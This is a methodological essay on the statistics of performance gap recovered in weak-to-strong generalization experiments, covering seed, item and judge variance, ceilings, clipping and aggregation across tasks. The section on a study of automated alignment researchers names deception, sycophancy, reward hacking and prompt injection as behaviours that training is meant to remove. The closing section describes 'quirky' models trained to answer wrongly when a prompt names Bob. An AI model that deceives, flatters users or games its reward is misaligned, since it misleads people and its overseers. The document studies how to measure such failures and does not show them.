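A chatbot that answers a question twice may be right once and wrong once. The variance of its score on a random question therefore has two parts, as Miller shows: how much the chance of a right answer varies between questions, and how much single answers vary around that chance. Averaging several answers to each question shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging four answers per question halves the total variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

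In paired comparisons, answer sampling is usually the larger part of the random variation, according to Wang. Collecting more answers per question reduces it and is easier than adding questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison at typical accuracies needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over several answers per question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

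Some researchers run the same test several times and report the spread of the scores as their error bar. Every run uses the same questions, so the spread doesn't include the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. Wang considers this acceptable only if the researchers care about just those questions.

Even at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, its answers can vary between runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero, and 16 answers changed between right and wrong. Most of these changes came from the server processing many requests together, but four answers still changed when the requests were sent one at a time.

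When a person or model judges the outcome, the judge is another source of variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this on a safety benchmark with a panel of three judge models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Adding test items does not reduce the error that comes from the judge, so an interval that ignores this error becomes falsely precise as the test grows. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

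These figures are for rating the safety of responses and may not carry over to debate. In a debate experiment, the same judge usually supplies all three scores, so a generally careless judge affects them all. A judge who is unusually easy to persuade mainly affects the score after a debate, and that error directly changes PGR. If every judge sees every question, judges and questions are crossed, and researchers should resample both. Each debate transcript, however, belongs to only one question, and two judges who read the same transcript are both affected by chance variation in how the debaters performed.

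Whether to treat the choice of judge as random depends on the claim. A team can treat the judge as fixed if it chose one judge model deliberately and only wants to describe debates judged by that model. Supporting the broader claim that debate helps weak judges requires testing more than one weak judge.

### Students share their supervisor's luck

A weak-to-strong student is nested within its supervisor because it learns only from that supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's training went badly, or its mistakes are easy to imitate, every student trained on its labels performs worse. Training ten students on the same labels shows how much the students differ from one another, but not how they would have done under another supervisor.

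Let a² be the variance in student scores that comes from the supervisor, and b² the variance from the student's own seed. With J supervisors and K students for each, the average student score has variance

$$\text{var}(\bar S) = \frac{a^2}{J} + \frac{b^2}{JK}$$

With a single supervisor, the first term stays at a² no matter how many students there are. The table shows four ways to use ten student runs if a and b are both one percentage point.

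| Supervisors | Students per supervisor | Standard error of the average student score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.05 points |
| 2 | 5 | 0.77 points |
| 5 | 2 | 0.55 points |
| 10 | 1 | 0.45 points |

For a given number of student runs, the best design uses a new supervisor for every student. The extra supervisors add little compute because they are small models. The only drawback is that this design can't separate a from b, because that requires at least two students for some of the supervisors.

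The supervisor's luck also changes the weak score, and the effect on PGR depends on how much of it the student inherits. Suppose a supervisor lands one point above its usual accuracy, and its student gains a fraction λ of that point. To a first approximation, PGR then changes by

$$\frac{\lambda - (1-R)}{G} \times 0.01$$

In the wide-gap example, with a true PGR of 0.5 and a gap of 10 points, suppose the supervisor scores one point higher by chance. PGR falls by about 0.05 if the student inherits none of that point, rises by about 0.05 if it inherits all of it, and stays the same if it inherits half. Chance variation in the supervisor's score may therefore affect PGR a great deal or not at all, and measuring the effect requires pairing each student's score with its own supervisor's score. An analysis that averages student and supervisor scores separately and treats them as independent can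 produce an interval that is too wide or too narrow.

### A published PGR and its ±

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student learns better from several weak supervisors than from one. Their results for single supervisors show how much an error bar can leave out. One supervisor, the small model Pythia-1.4B, scored 0.685 on 1,000 yes-or-no science items. The ceiling, a fine-tuned Qwen-7B, scored 0.898. Students trained on Pythia's labels scored 0.775 ± 0.009, with a reported PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042.

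The ± is the standard deviation over three runs with different random seeds. The supervisor and ceiling each have a single score with no ±. Dividing the students' spread of 0.009 by the 0.213 gap between those two scores gives 0.042, so the spread in PGR appears to come from this division, which treats the gap as exactly known. The same division reproduces the published spread, within rounding, for four of the five single supervisors.

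The range 0.421 ± 0.042 is narrower than a confidence interval, though a reader could easily mistake it for one. There are several reasons for the difference, which the table adds one at a time.

| Variation included | Standard error of PGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Student seeds, three runs | 0.024 | 0.32 to 0.53 |
| Also the choice of 1,000 test items | 0.080 | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Also the seeds of one supervisor and one ceiling model | 0.085 | 0.25 to 0.59 |

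The first row divides 0.042 by √3 to get the standard error of an average of three runs, then multiplies by 4.30, the t multiplier for three measurements. The second row adds the error from the test items, calculated as if the arms were independent. This error is 0.076, about three times the error from the student seeds, so the published ± reflects one of the smaller sources of error. Pairing the arms by item would reduce the item error, but it requires item-level results. If the student disagreed with the ceiling on 20% of items and with the supervisor on 25%, and the ceiling and supervisor disagreed on 30%, the 0.076 would fall to about 0.059.

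The last row assumes that the supervisor and the ceiling vary between seeds as much as the students did, which is a guess. Including this variation widens the interval only slightly because the gap is large, about 12 standard errors if test items are the only source of error. Even the widest interval excludes zero, so the students did recover part of the gap, but the data can't distinguish recovering a quarter of it from recovering half.

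PGR is less certain for the narrower gaps in the same paper. On a task where the model extracts details such as times and places from a request, the supervisor OPT-1.3B scored 0.665 and the ceiling 0.748. Three students averaged 0.660 ± 0.059, for a PGR of −0.066 ± 0.715. The 95% interval from the three student runs alone would be −1.8 to 1.7.

### How many training runs?

Three runs are common and are enough to detect a large effect, but too few to measure the spread between seeds. If scores vary normally between seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the value measured in three runs, which is why the t multiplier is so large. In units of the measured standard deviation, the 95% interval for an average extends 9.0 either side with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Going from three runs to five halves the interval, and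 each later run narrows it much less.

*Phantom Gains* reports an experiment in which the sign of the result depended on the seed. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems, keeping only those that agreed with a majority vote of eight attempts. On a matched set of 175 test problems, accuracy changed by +4.0 points with the first seed, −2.8 with the second and −1.0 with the third. A team that ran only the first seed would have reported that the method works, but the 95% interval for the average change is −8.7 to 8.8 points.

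The pattern recurred on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, where the changes were +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. But when Xu and colleagues trained the same model on solutions from a stronger teacher, AIME accuracy rose by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points. Three seeds are enough to measure that effect, with an interval of 11 to 18 points.

None of these experiments measured PGR, but with a 10-point gap, a swing from +4.0 to −2.8 points would change it by 0.68. Self-training on a majority vote resembles the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues in that the model learns partly from its own answers, so students trained with that loss could plausibly be sensitive to the seed too.

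Other recent work disagrees about how large seed variance is, probably because it depends on the task and the training recipe:

- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training variation was roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test items.
- *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports only 0.3 points of variation over three training runs.
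- Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found relatively stable performance across seeds when they trained models on worked solutions.
- Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation*, reran nine headline comparisons from a single-seed experiment with three seeds each. All nine effects shrank and none was significant, though eight still pointed the same way. Some shrinkage is normal for results picked out because they looked good.

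A seed variance borrowed from another paper is therefore a poor substitute for a few runs of one's own.

Adding more runs eventually stops helping because it doesn't reduce the error from having a limited number of test questions. In the wide-gap example, suppose every pair of models disagrees on 20% of the 1,000 questions, and each arm's accuracy varies independently between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The standard error of PGR is 0.17 with one run per arm and 0.13 with five. With unlimited runs, it would still be 0.12.

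### Splits that overlap

Changing the seed while keeping the same training data leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of data, which may be larger. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks from image recognition to language, with 200 runs for most sources. Redrawing the data caused the most variation. Changing the model's random starting values, the only source many papers vary, generally caused less than half as much variance. The models were small by today's standards, but the paper's advice to vary as many sources as possible in every run still holds. A run with a new split, supervisor and student samples all of these sources at once and takes hardly more compute than a run with only a new student.

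Redrawn splits of one dataset are not independent, however. The same questions keep turning up in the test portion, and the training portions overlap as well, so the scores resemble each other more than scores from truly new data would. The usual standard error, which divides the variance S² between K splits by K, is then too small. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed replacing S²/K with

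$$\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_\text{test}}{n_\text{train}}\right) S^2$$

The second term doesn't shrink as K grows. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 splits, each using 90% of the data for training, in which one algorithm beat another by 2.5 points on average with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The difference is 4.4 standard errors under the naive test but 1.7 after the correction, which is no longer significant.

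Hase and colleagues redrew the split with each of five seeds, and one of their datasets had 603 hard questions. If 160 were used for training and 443 for testing, the test-to-training ratio in the formula would be 2.8, and the corrected standard error would be nearly four times the naive one. That correction may be too large. *Beyond Differences* (2026) estimates the correlation between seeds from how much their test sets and training sets overlap, weighting each overlap by how much of the variance that type of set causes. If the two types contributed equally to the variance here, the correlation would be 0.5 and the standard error about 2.4 times the naive one.

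The correction is a rule of thumb. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no unbiased estimate of this variance exists among the usual kinds of estimator, as Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) explain in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows that, in one family of tests, the correction overstates the variance with few splits and understates it with many. Eve and colleagues also found that extra splits help more than the correction implies. With 20% of the data used for testing, it predicts little benefit beyond five splits, but in their experiments on real data, 20 splits could help as much as an elevenfold increase in test data.

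Many weak-to-strong experiments avoid overlapping test sets by using one fixed test set and redrawing only the training data. They don't need the correction for shared test questions, but the differences between runs no longer reflect which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Researchers have to add that source of variation separately.

### Resampling every level

Sellam and colleagues designed a bootstrap for data with several sources of random variation. It resamples the training seeds and the test items separately, then recomputes the result from the models and items drawn. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 pretrained copies for each and a test covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so resampling only one would have overstated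 the evidence.

Adapted to PGR, the procedure is:

1. Draw supervisors with replacement. Each brings along its own weak score and all the students trained on its labels.
2. Draw ceiling runs with replacement, independently of the supervisors.
3. Draw clusters of test questions with replacement, and use the same clusters for every model. If there are several judges, draw them too.
4. Average the scores within each arm and record the gain S − W and the gap C − W.
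5. Repeat a few thousand times, and put the variances and covariance of the recorded gains and gaps into Fieller's formula.

The last step avoids the percentile method's problems when the gap is small. If the training data also changed between runs, each supervisor should stay paired with its own data split, and the overlap correction still applies.

With few training runs the bootstrap is overconfident. Drawing from three supervisors with replacement understates the standard error by about 18% on average, and the procedure has no equivalent of the 4.30 multiplier. Where training runs cause most of the variation, the interval would be roughly 2.7 times too narrow. It is safer to add up the parts directly. For J supervisors and M ceiling runs,

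$$V(r) \approx \frac{\text{var}_j\big(\bar S_j - (1-r)W_j\big)}{J} + \frac{r^2\,\text{var}_m(C_m)}{M} + \text{SE}^2_\text{questions}(r)$$

The first term measures variation across supervisors, with each supervisor paired with the average score of its own students, so it includes seed variation in both and any chance variation they share. The last term measures variation across questions. It is the clustered, paired variance of the u values, with each arm's answers averaged over its runs. The sum counts a little of the variation twice, so the interval tends to be too wide. The multiplier should come from the t-distribution if the first two terms dominate, but 1.96 is close enough if the last one does. For comparisons among many methods on one test, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a single model with random effects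 for questions or clusters, which reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas when there are only two methods.

Neither approach can estimate variation that the experiment did not sample. If a bootstrap resamples a single supervisor, it draws the same one every time, so the estimated variance between supervisors is zero. When an arm has only one run, researchers can either describe the result as conditional on the model from that run or use a variance estimated from similar runs and state its source.

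## What do values above one or below zero mean?

If the measured gap is positive, a PGR above 1 means that the student outscored the ceiling model, and a PGR below 0 means that it scored lower than its supervisor. There are three possible explanations. Chance may have put the scores in the wrong order. The student may really be better than a well-trained ceiling model, or worse than its supervisor. Or the endpoint may be a poor choice. For example, even a mediocre student can beat a badly trained ceiling model.

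### Students that beat their ceiling

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported PGRs above 100% in three of four settings. The experiments used two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH. A small chat model supervised a large pretrained model from the same family, with Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 7B supervising DeepSeek 67B.

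The small model answered each training question ten times, and the large model trained only on the questions where enough of those answers agreed. This filter removed many wrong labels but also many of the hard questions. So the newly trained large model answered the discarded questions, and the researchers added the answers it gave consistently. They then trained a fresh copy of the large model on the combined set.

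| Setting | Weak | Plain student | Two-stage student | Ceiling | Two-stage PGR | Lead over ceiling, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 120.5% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 121.3% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 126.8% | 0.9 |

In the fourth setting, DeepSeek on GSM8K, PGR rose from 51% with plain fine-tuning to 90%.

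The last column assumes independent arms and counts only the error from the choice of test questions (1,319 for GSM8K and 500 for MATH). None of the three leads reaches one standard error, and the pooled lead is 1.3 standard errors. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the Fieller interval for PGR is 0.72 to 2.3. The evidence for the method itself is much stronger, because the two-stage student beat the plain student on the same test by 6.3 points, or 3.9 standard errors.

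Shi and colleagues were concerned that 500 problems might be too few, so they retested the DeepSeek models on 5,000. Of the 13 students they had trained with different filter settings, seven had a PGR above 100% on the small test, but only three did on the large one. The PGR of the student that had scored highest on this measure fell from 127% to 107%, as one would expect of a figure picked for being the highest. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor, which scored 9.3% on the larger test instead of 11.4%. That change alone would have lowered the top figure only to 121%. The rest of the fall came from a higher ceiling score and a lower student score.

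Values below zero need the same check. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a student on answers without worked reasoning. On GSM8K, the supervisor scored 14.6%, the student 13.6% and the ceiling 30.9%, which gives a PGR of −6%. They concluded that weak-to-strong training on reasoning tasks needs worked solutions. The student scored only 0.7 standard errors below its supervisor, so it may not be worse. But the upper end of the 95% interval for its gain is 1.7 points, so it recovered little or none of the 16-point gap.

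### The ceiling is one training run

The ceiling is the score of one model after one kind of training, and other kinds give other scores, although Burns and colleagues treat it as everything the strong model knows. On a subset of their language datasets, they froze the strong model and trained only a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal activations. With correct labels, the probe averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct labels, it scored 78%, which is above the probe ceiling and below the fine-tuning ceiling.

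PGR also depends on how much data is used to train the ceiling model. The ImageNet ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9% came from linear probes trained on only 40,000 images. If more data had raised the 63.7% ceiling by 5 points while the student's accuracy stayed the same, PGR would have been 34% instead of 58%. But the student also had only 40,000 images, so the original comparison is fair for the narrower question of how much of the benefit of correct labels on those images the weak labels provided.

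Researchers also choose when to stop training. A student that trains for too long on weak labels starts to copy its supervisor's mistakes. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that stopping each student when its accuracy on the correct answers peaked raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with a stopping rule based on the weak labels. They call stopping at this peak cheating, because nobody would have the correct answers in the situation the experiment imitates. The ceiling model is allowed to see correct labels, so researchers can legitimately use a separate set of correctly labelled questions to choose its stopping point. If they stop the student at its peak but let the ceiling model overfit, they inflate PGR by raising the student's accuracy and lowering the ceiling model's.

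An under-tuned ceiling inflates every positive PGR by the same factor. If the gap would be 10 points with a well-tuned ceiling but the ceiling run falls 2 points short, the measured gap is 8 points and every PGR is 1.25 times too large. A method that recovers 40% of the gap appears to recover 50%, and one that recovers 80% appears to match the ceiling. The problem is hard to notice because the ranking of the methods doesn't change. Unlike random error in the ceiling score, this error doesn't shrink with more test questions. It is also likely, because researchers tend to put most of their tuning effort into the method they are proposing.

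Shi and colleagues' results would be sensitive to the ceiling. If the GSM8K ceiling were 85% instead of 80.4%, the two-stage student's PGR would be 66%.

### The lower endpoint

The chess experiments of Burns and colleagues showed that weak supervision can leave a student worse than the same model with no fine-tuning, and PGR doesn't reveal this. The strong models had seen many chess games in pretraining, all between players rated at least 1800, so they were hard to beat even without fine-tuning.

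Let Z be the strong model's score with no task training, often called its zero-shot score. The PGR at which training starts to help is

$$R_0 = \frac{Z - W}{C - W}$$

If the supervisor scores 40%, the untrained strong model 60% and the ceiling 70%, then R₀ is 67%. A student that recovers half of the gap scores 55%, which is 5 points lower than the strong model scored before training. Researchers can use S − Z to test whether training improves on plain prompting, without needing the supervisor's score or the ceiling.

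Prompting can also perform as well as fine-tuning on language tasks. Burns and colleagues compared the two on seven of their datasets. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. When the weak supervisor labelled the five examples, prompting the largest models still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. They suspect that seeing similar tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, so prompting's advantage might not carry over to tasks that are new to the model.

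Another useful baseline is the strong model fine-tuned directly on the small set of correct labels that trained the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical analysis of weak-to-strong training, studies PGR alongside an "outperforming ratio" that compares the student with this baseline. If the strong model learns more from a few hundred correct labels than from thousands of weak ones, the weak supervisor is unnecessary, even if PGR is high.

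Papers also differ in how they produce the weak score (W). Burns and colleagues usually fine-tuned the supervisor on the task, whereas Shi and colleagues used chat models without further training. Fine-tuning those chat models might have raised both W and the quality of the labels.

### Telling the explanations apart

When a PGR falls outside the range from 0 to 1, researchers can work through these steps:

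1. Test the gap. If C − W is not clearly positive, the ratio's size and sign mean little, and only the separate scores are worth interpreting.
2. Test S − C for a PGR above 1, or W − S for one below 0. Compare the models question by question and include the variation between training runs. If the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors, chance is a sufficient explanation.
3. If the difference is significant but the method was the best of several, repeat the test on new questions with the same settings.
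4. Improve the suspect endpoint. Give the ceiling model the same extra training steps, the same style of worked solutions and as much tuning as the student had. For a PGR below 0, check that the scoring program can read the student's answers, and measure the supervisor with the same prompt and answer format.
5. Treat a difference that survives all this as a real effect.

The results of Shi and colleagues stop at step 2. Their experiment would need about 19,000 questions per arm to have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 1.1 points on GSM8K, or fewer with a paired comparison.

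The two-stage students may still have truly outperformed the ceiling model. A model may learn more from clear, consistent solutions written by another model than from terse ones written by people, even if the terse ones reach the correct answers. If the ceiling model trained on the datasets' own solutions, the students may have had this advantage. Step 4 would train the ceiling model on solutions in the same style that all reach the correct answer, which would show whether the lead came from the solutions or from the supervision method.

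### Accuracy, log-odds or loss

PGR also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose that three models answer yes-or-no questions by sampling. On every question, the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60, the student 0.90 and the ceiling 0.99, so these are also their accuracies. The loss in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the quantity that most language models are trained to minimise.

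| Scale | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 77% |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 43% |
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 81% |

The step from 0.90 to 0.99 is less than a quarter of the gap in accuracy but more than half of the gap in log-odds, because the ceiling model makes a tenth as many errors as the student. Log-odds may be the better scale when rare failures matter most, and accuracy when every correct answer counts equally. Either is defensible if the researchers choose it before they see the results.

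Converting accuracy to log-odds can't move a PGR past 0 or 1, because it keeps the three scores in the same order. Switching to measured loss can, because loss also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose the student is still right 90% of the time but assigns 99.9% probability to every answer it gives, while the other two models' confidence matches their accuracy. The student's average loss is 0.69, slightly worse than its supervisor's 0.67. Its PGR is 77% in accuracy and −3% in loss. A method such as the confidence loss, which trains students to give confident answers, could plausibly produce a smaller difference of this kind.

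Theoretical work often computes PGR from excess risk, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Dong and colleagues do so for regression with labels that contain unpredictable noise. This noise adds the same amount to the expected squared error of all three models, so excess risk and expected squared error give the same PGR.

### Scores with a fixed ceiling

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 avoids the ceiling run altogether. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Anthropic's earlier 2026 study had agents raise PGR itself. Here, they raised the "safety headroom closed", which for each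 benchmark is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{score}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. When the score is a success rate, the right-hand side is the fraction of the model's failures that training removed.

For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods and used each one to train an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes. An automatic evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, or zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them.

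The best methods closed 26% of the headroom for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. These were the lowest figure, an intermediate one and the highest. Each figure is the best result from a set of attempts, usually about 150, so Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are biased upward. But for all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

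With the ceiling fixed at 1, the variance of the ratio R loses a term. With independent errors, it is

$$\text{var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{\text{var}(\text{score}) + (1-R)^2\,\text{var}(\text{baseline})}{(1-\text{baseline})^2}$$

The denominator can't be negative, and no method can score above 100%. Noise falls only modestly. In the earlier wide-gap example, the ceiling contributed just 14% of the variance. The greater benefit is that nobody can inflate the result by tuning the ceiling run badly.

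A perfect score may be unreachable, which is a drawback of using it as the ceiling. In a further experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in an automated audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. With the released model as the ceiling, the agent's score would be roughly 90%. Both figures are useful, because 65% shows how far the model is from perfect behaviour and 90% shows how close the agent came to Anthropic's own training.

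A fixed ceiling doesn't help when the baseline is already close to it. The table shows three benchmarks of 200 questions each, about the average size in the study. In every row, training removes 60% of the failures.

| Baseline | Score after training | Expected failures before and after | Standard error of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 100 and 40 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 20 and 8 | 0.16 |
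| 0.98 | 0.992 | 4 and 1.6 | 0.37 |

Precision depends on the number of failures, so 200 questions give an imprecise estimate if the model fails only four of them. Chen and colleagues therefore used only benchmarks with a baseline below 0.9. They also required a baseline above 0.05, because a model that almost always fails may be unable to do the task, which is a different problem from misbehaviour.

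Error in the baseline also remains, and it affects every method that uses the same measurement. If a model's true score is 0.50 but its baseline is measured as 0.45 by chance, a method that does nothing will appear to close 9% of the headroom on average. Chen and colleagues chose the eligible model with the most room to improve for each behaviour, which favours models whose baselines were low by chance. Measuring the baseline again after choosing the model would remove this bias.

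For larger open models, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of behaviour together and changed the formula. They explain that most of the ten were already near the safe end before training, so a single failure to improve would have reduced the whole score to zero. The new score averages only the behaviours that improved and multiplies the result by the fraction that improved. The explanation doesn't fit the two open models well, because they averaged 6.2 and 6.5 in audits before training, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10. But the problem is real for any model that is already well behaved.

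### Clipping

Clipping impossible-looking PGRs, by replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, biases the results. If a method does nothing, its measured PGR should be negative about half the time. Clipping raises those negative values to 0 but leaves most of the positive ones unchanged, so the method appears to help on average.

With a supervisor accuracy of 0.70, a ceiling of 0.80 and 1,000 questions per arm, clipped PGR would average about 0.08 for a method that does no better than the supervisor (true PGR 0) and 0.93 for one that matches the ceiling (true PGR 1). With a ceiling of 0.72, the averages would be about 0.37 and 0.63. Averaging clipped values over many repeated experiments would reduce the noise but not this bias.

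Clipping also hides harm. In one test, Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, the planting of malicious instructions in text that a model reads. The winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark but scored −12% on another, so the model failed about 12% more often there than before training. Clipping would have changed the second result to 0, as if the method had made no difference.

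The geometric mean in the main experiments similarly gives a score of 0 to any method that leaves even one benchmark at or below its baseline. A useless method can still score above 0 by chance, which would happen about one time in eight on three benchmarks with independent errors. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence of progress. In a separate audit for deception, a method with a barely positive score made the model significantly worse, from 7.5 before training to 8.1 after.

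Researchers who are confident that the true PGR lies between 0 and 1 can clip the confidence interval to that range. An interval of −0.2 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5, and clipping does not change how often such intervals contain the true value. The estimate should stay as measured, even if it is −0.1 or 1.2.

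## How should results be combined across tasks and model pairs?

When researchers want one overall figure for a technique tested on many tasks, the safest default is to average the scores across tasks first and then calculate a single PGR from those averages. Averaging the PGRs instead gives every task equal weight, including tasks with hardly any gap, whose PGRs can take almost any value. Clipping extreme values would reduce this problem but would also bias each PGR. Researchers can also use a median, an interquartile mean or a hierarchical model, each of which estimates a slightly different quantity.

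Combining repeated training runs on one task with one pair of models is simpler. All the runs estimate the same PGR, so averaging each arm's scores over the runs and computing one ratio from the averages loses nothing.

### Five tasks, one with a narrow gap

Suppose researchers compare methods A and B on five tasks, with 1,000 questions per arm.

| Task | Weak | Ceiling | Student A | Student B | PGR of A | PGR of B |
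|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Method A's performance gap recovered is 0.2 higher than method B's on each of tasks 1 to 4. On task 5, the performance gap is one point, about half a standard error from zero, and B leads A by three points, which is only 1.7 standard errors. Yet B has the higher mean performance gap recovered across the five tasks because of its result on task 5.

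| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five PGRs | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| PGR of the averaged scores | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Median PGR | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The PGR of the averaged scores is itself a weighted mean of the task PGRs, with each task weighted by its gap:

$$\frac{\sum_i (S_i - W_i)}{\sum_i (C_i - W_i)} = \sum_i \frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j}\,R_i$$

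Task 5 therefore has 1.4% of the weight instead of 20%. Since both methods have the same supervisors and ceilings, this comparison amounts to comparing their students' average scores, 74.2% and 72.0%.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. With five tasks, that is roughly the average of the middle three.

A hierarchical model assumes that the true PGRs of the tasks vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, and that each measured PGR adds its own error, with standard error sᵢ. It estimates μ by weighting each task by 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), and then pulls each task's PGR towards μ:

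$$\tilde R_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}\,(\hat R_i - \mu)$$

For method A, a standard estimate of τ is 0.11. Task 5 has a standard error of about 3.1, so it gets less than a tenth of a percent of the weight, and its PGR moves from −1.0 to 0.60. Task 3 has a standard error of 0.17, and its PGR moves from 0.80 to 0.66. The 0.60 for task 5 comes almost entirely from the other four tasks, so it should not be quoted as a finding about task 5.

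This simple version takes its standard errors from the delta method, which fails on the tasks whose estimates need shrinking. A better version models the measured gains and gaps directly instead of their ratio. In both versions, five tasks are too few to estimate τ well, and the model assumes that narrow-gap tasks have the same typical PGR as wide-gap ones. If PGR changes with the size of the gap, shrinkage pulls the estimates for narrow-gap tasks towards the wrong value.

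### The quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with real data in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. On questions about capital cities, for example, "Bob" treats the most populous city in a region as its capital. The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activations to recover the true answer even when the prompt mentions Bob.

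They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. In the main test, they trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

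The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87 over 11 datasets, but the gap was much smaller on two of them. The floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93 for capitals, and both were 0.64 to two decimal places for a dataset about who wrote which books. Mallen and colleagues explain that the models found Bob's errors on these two datasets hard to learn. The table shows the resulting PGRs for their seven probing methods. The plain mean and the median are calculated from the 11 published PGRs for each method, and the last column is the paper's reported average.

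| Probing method | Capitals | Authors | Plain mean | Median | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means | −1.84 | 5.38 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | −2.91 | −3.34 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | −1.03 | −2.76 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | −3.67 | −1.43 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
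| CCS (largely unsupervised) | −6.68 | −14.59 | −1.46 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
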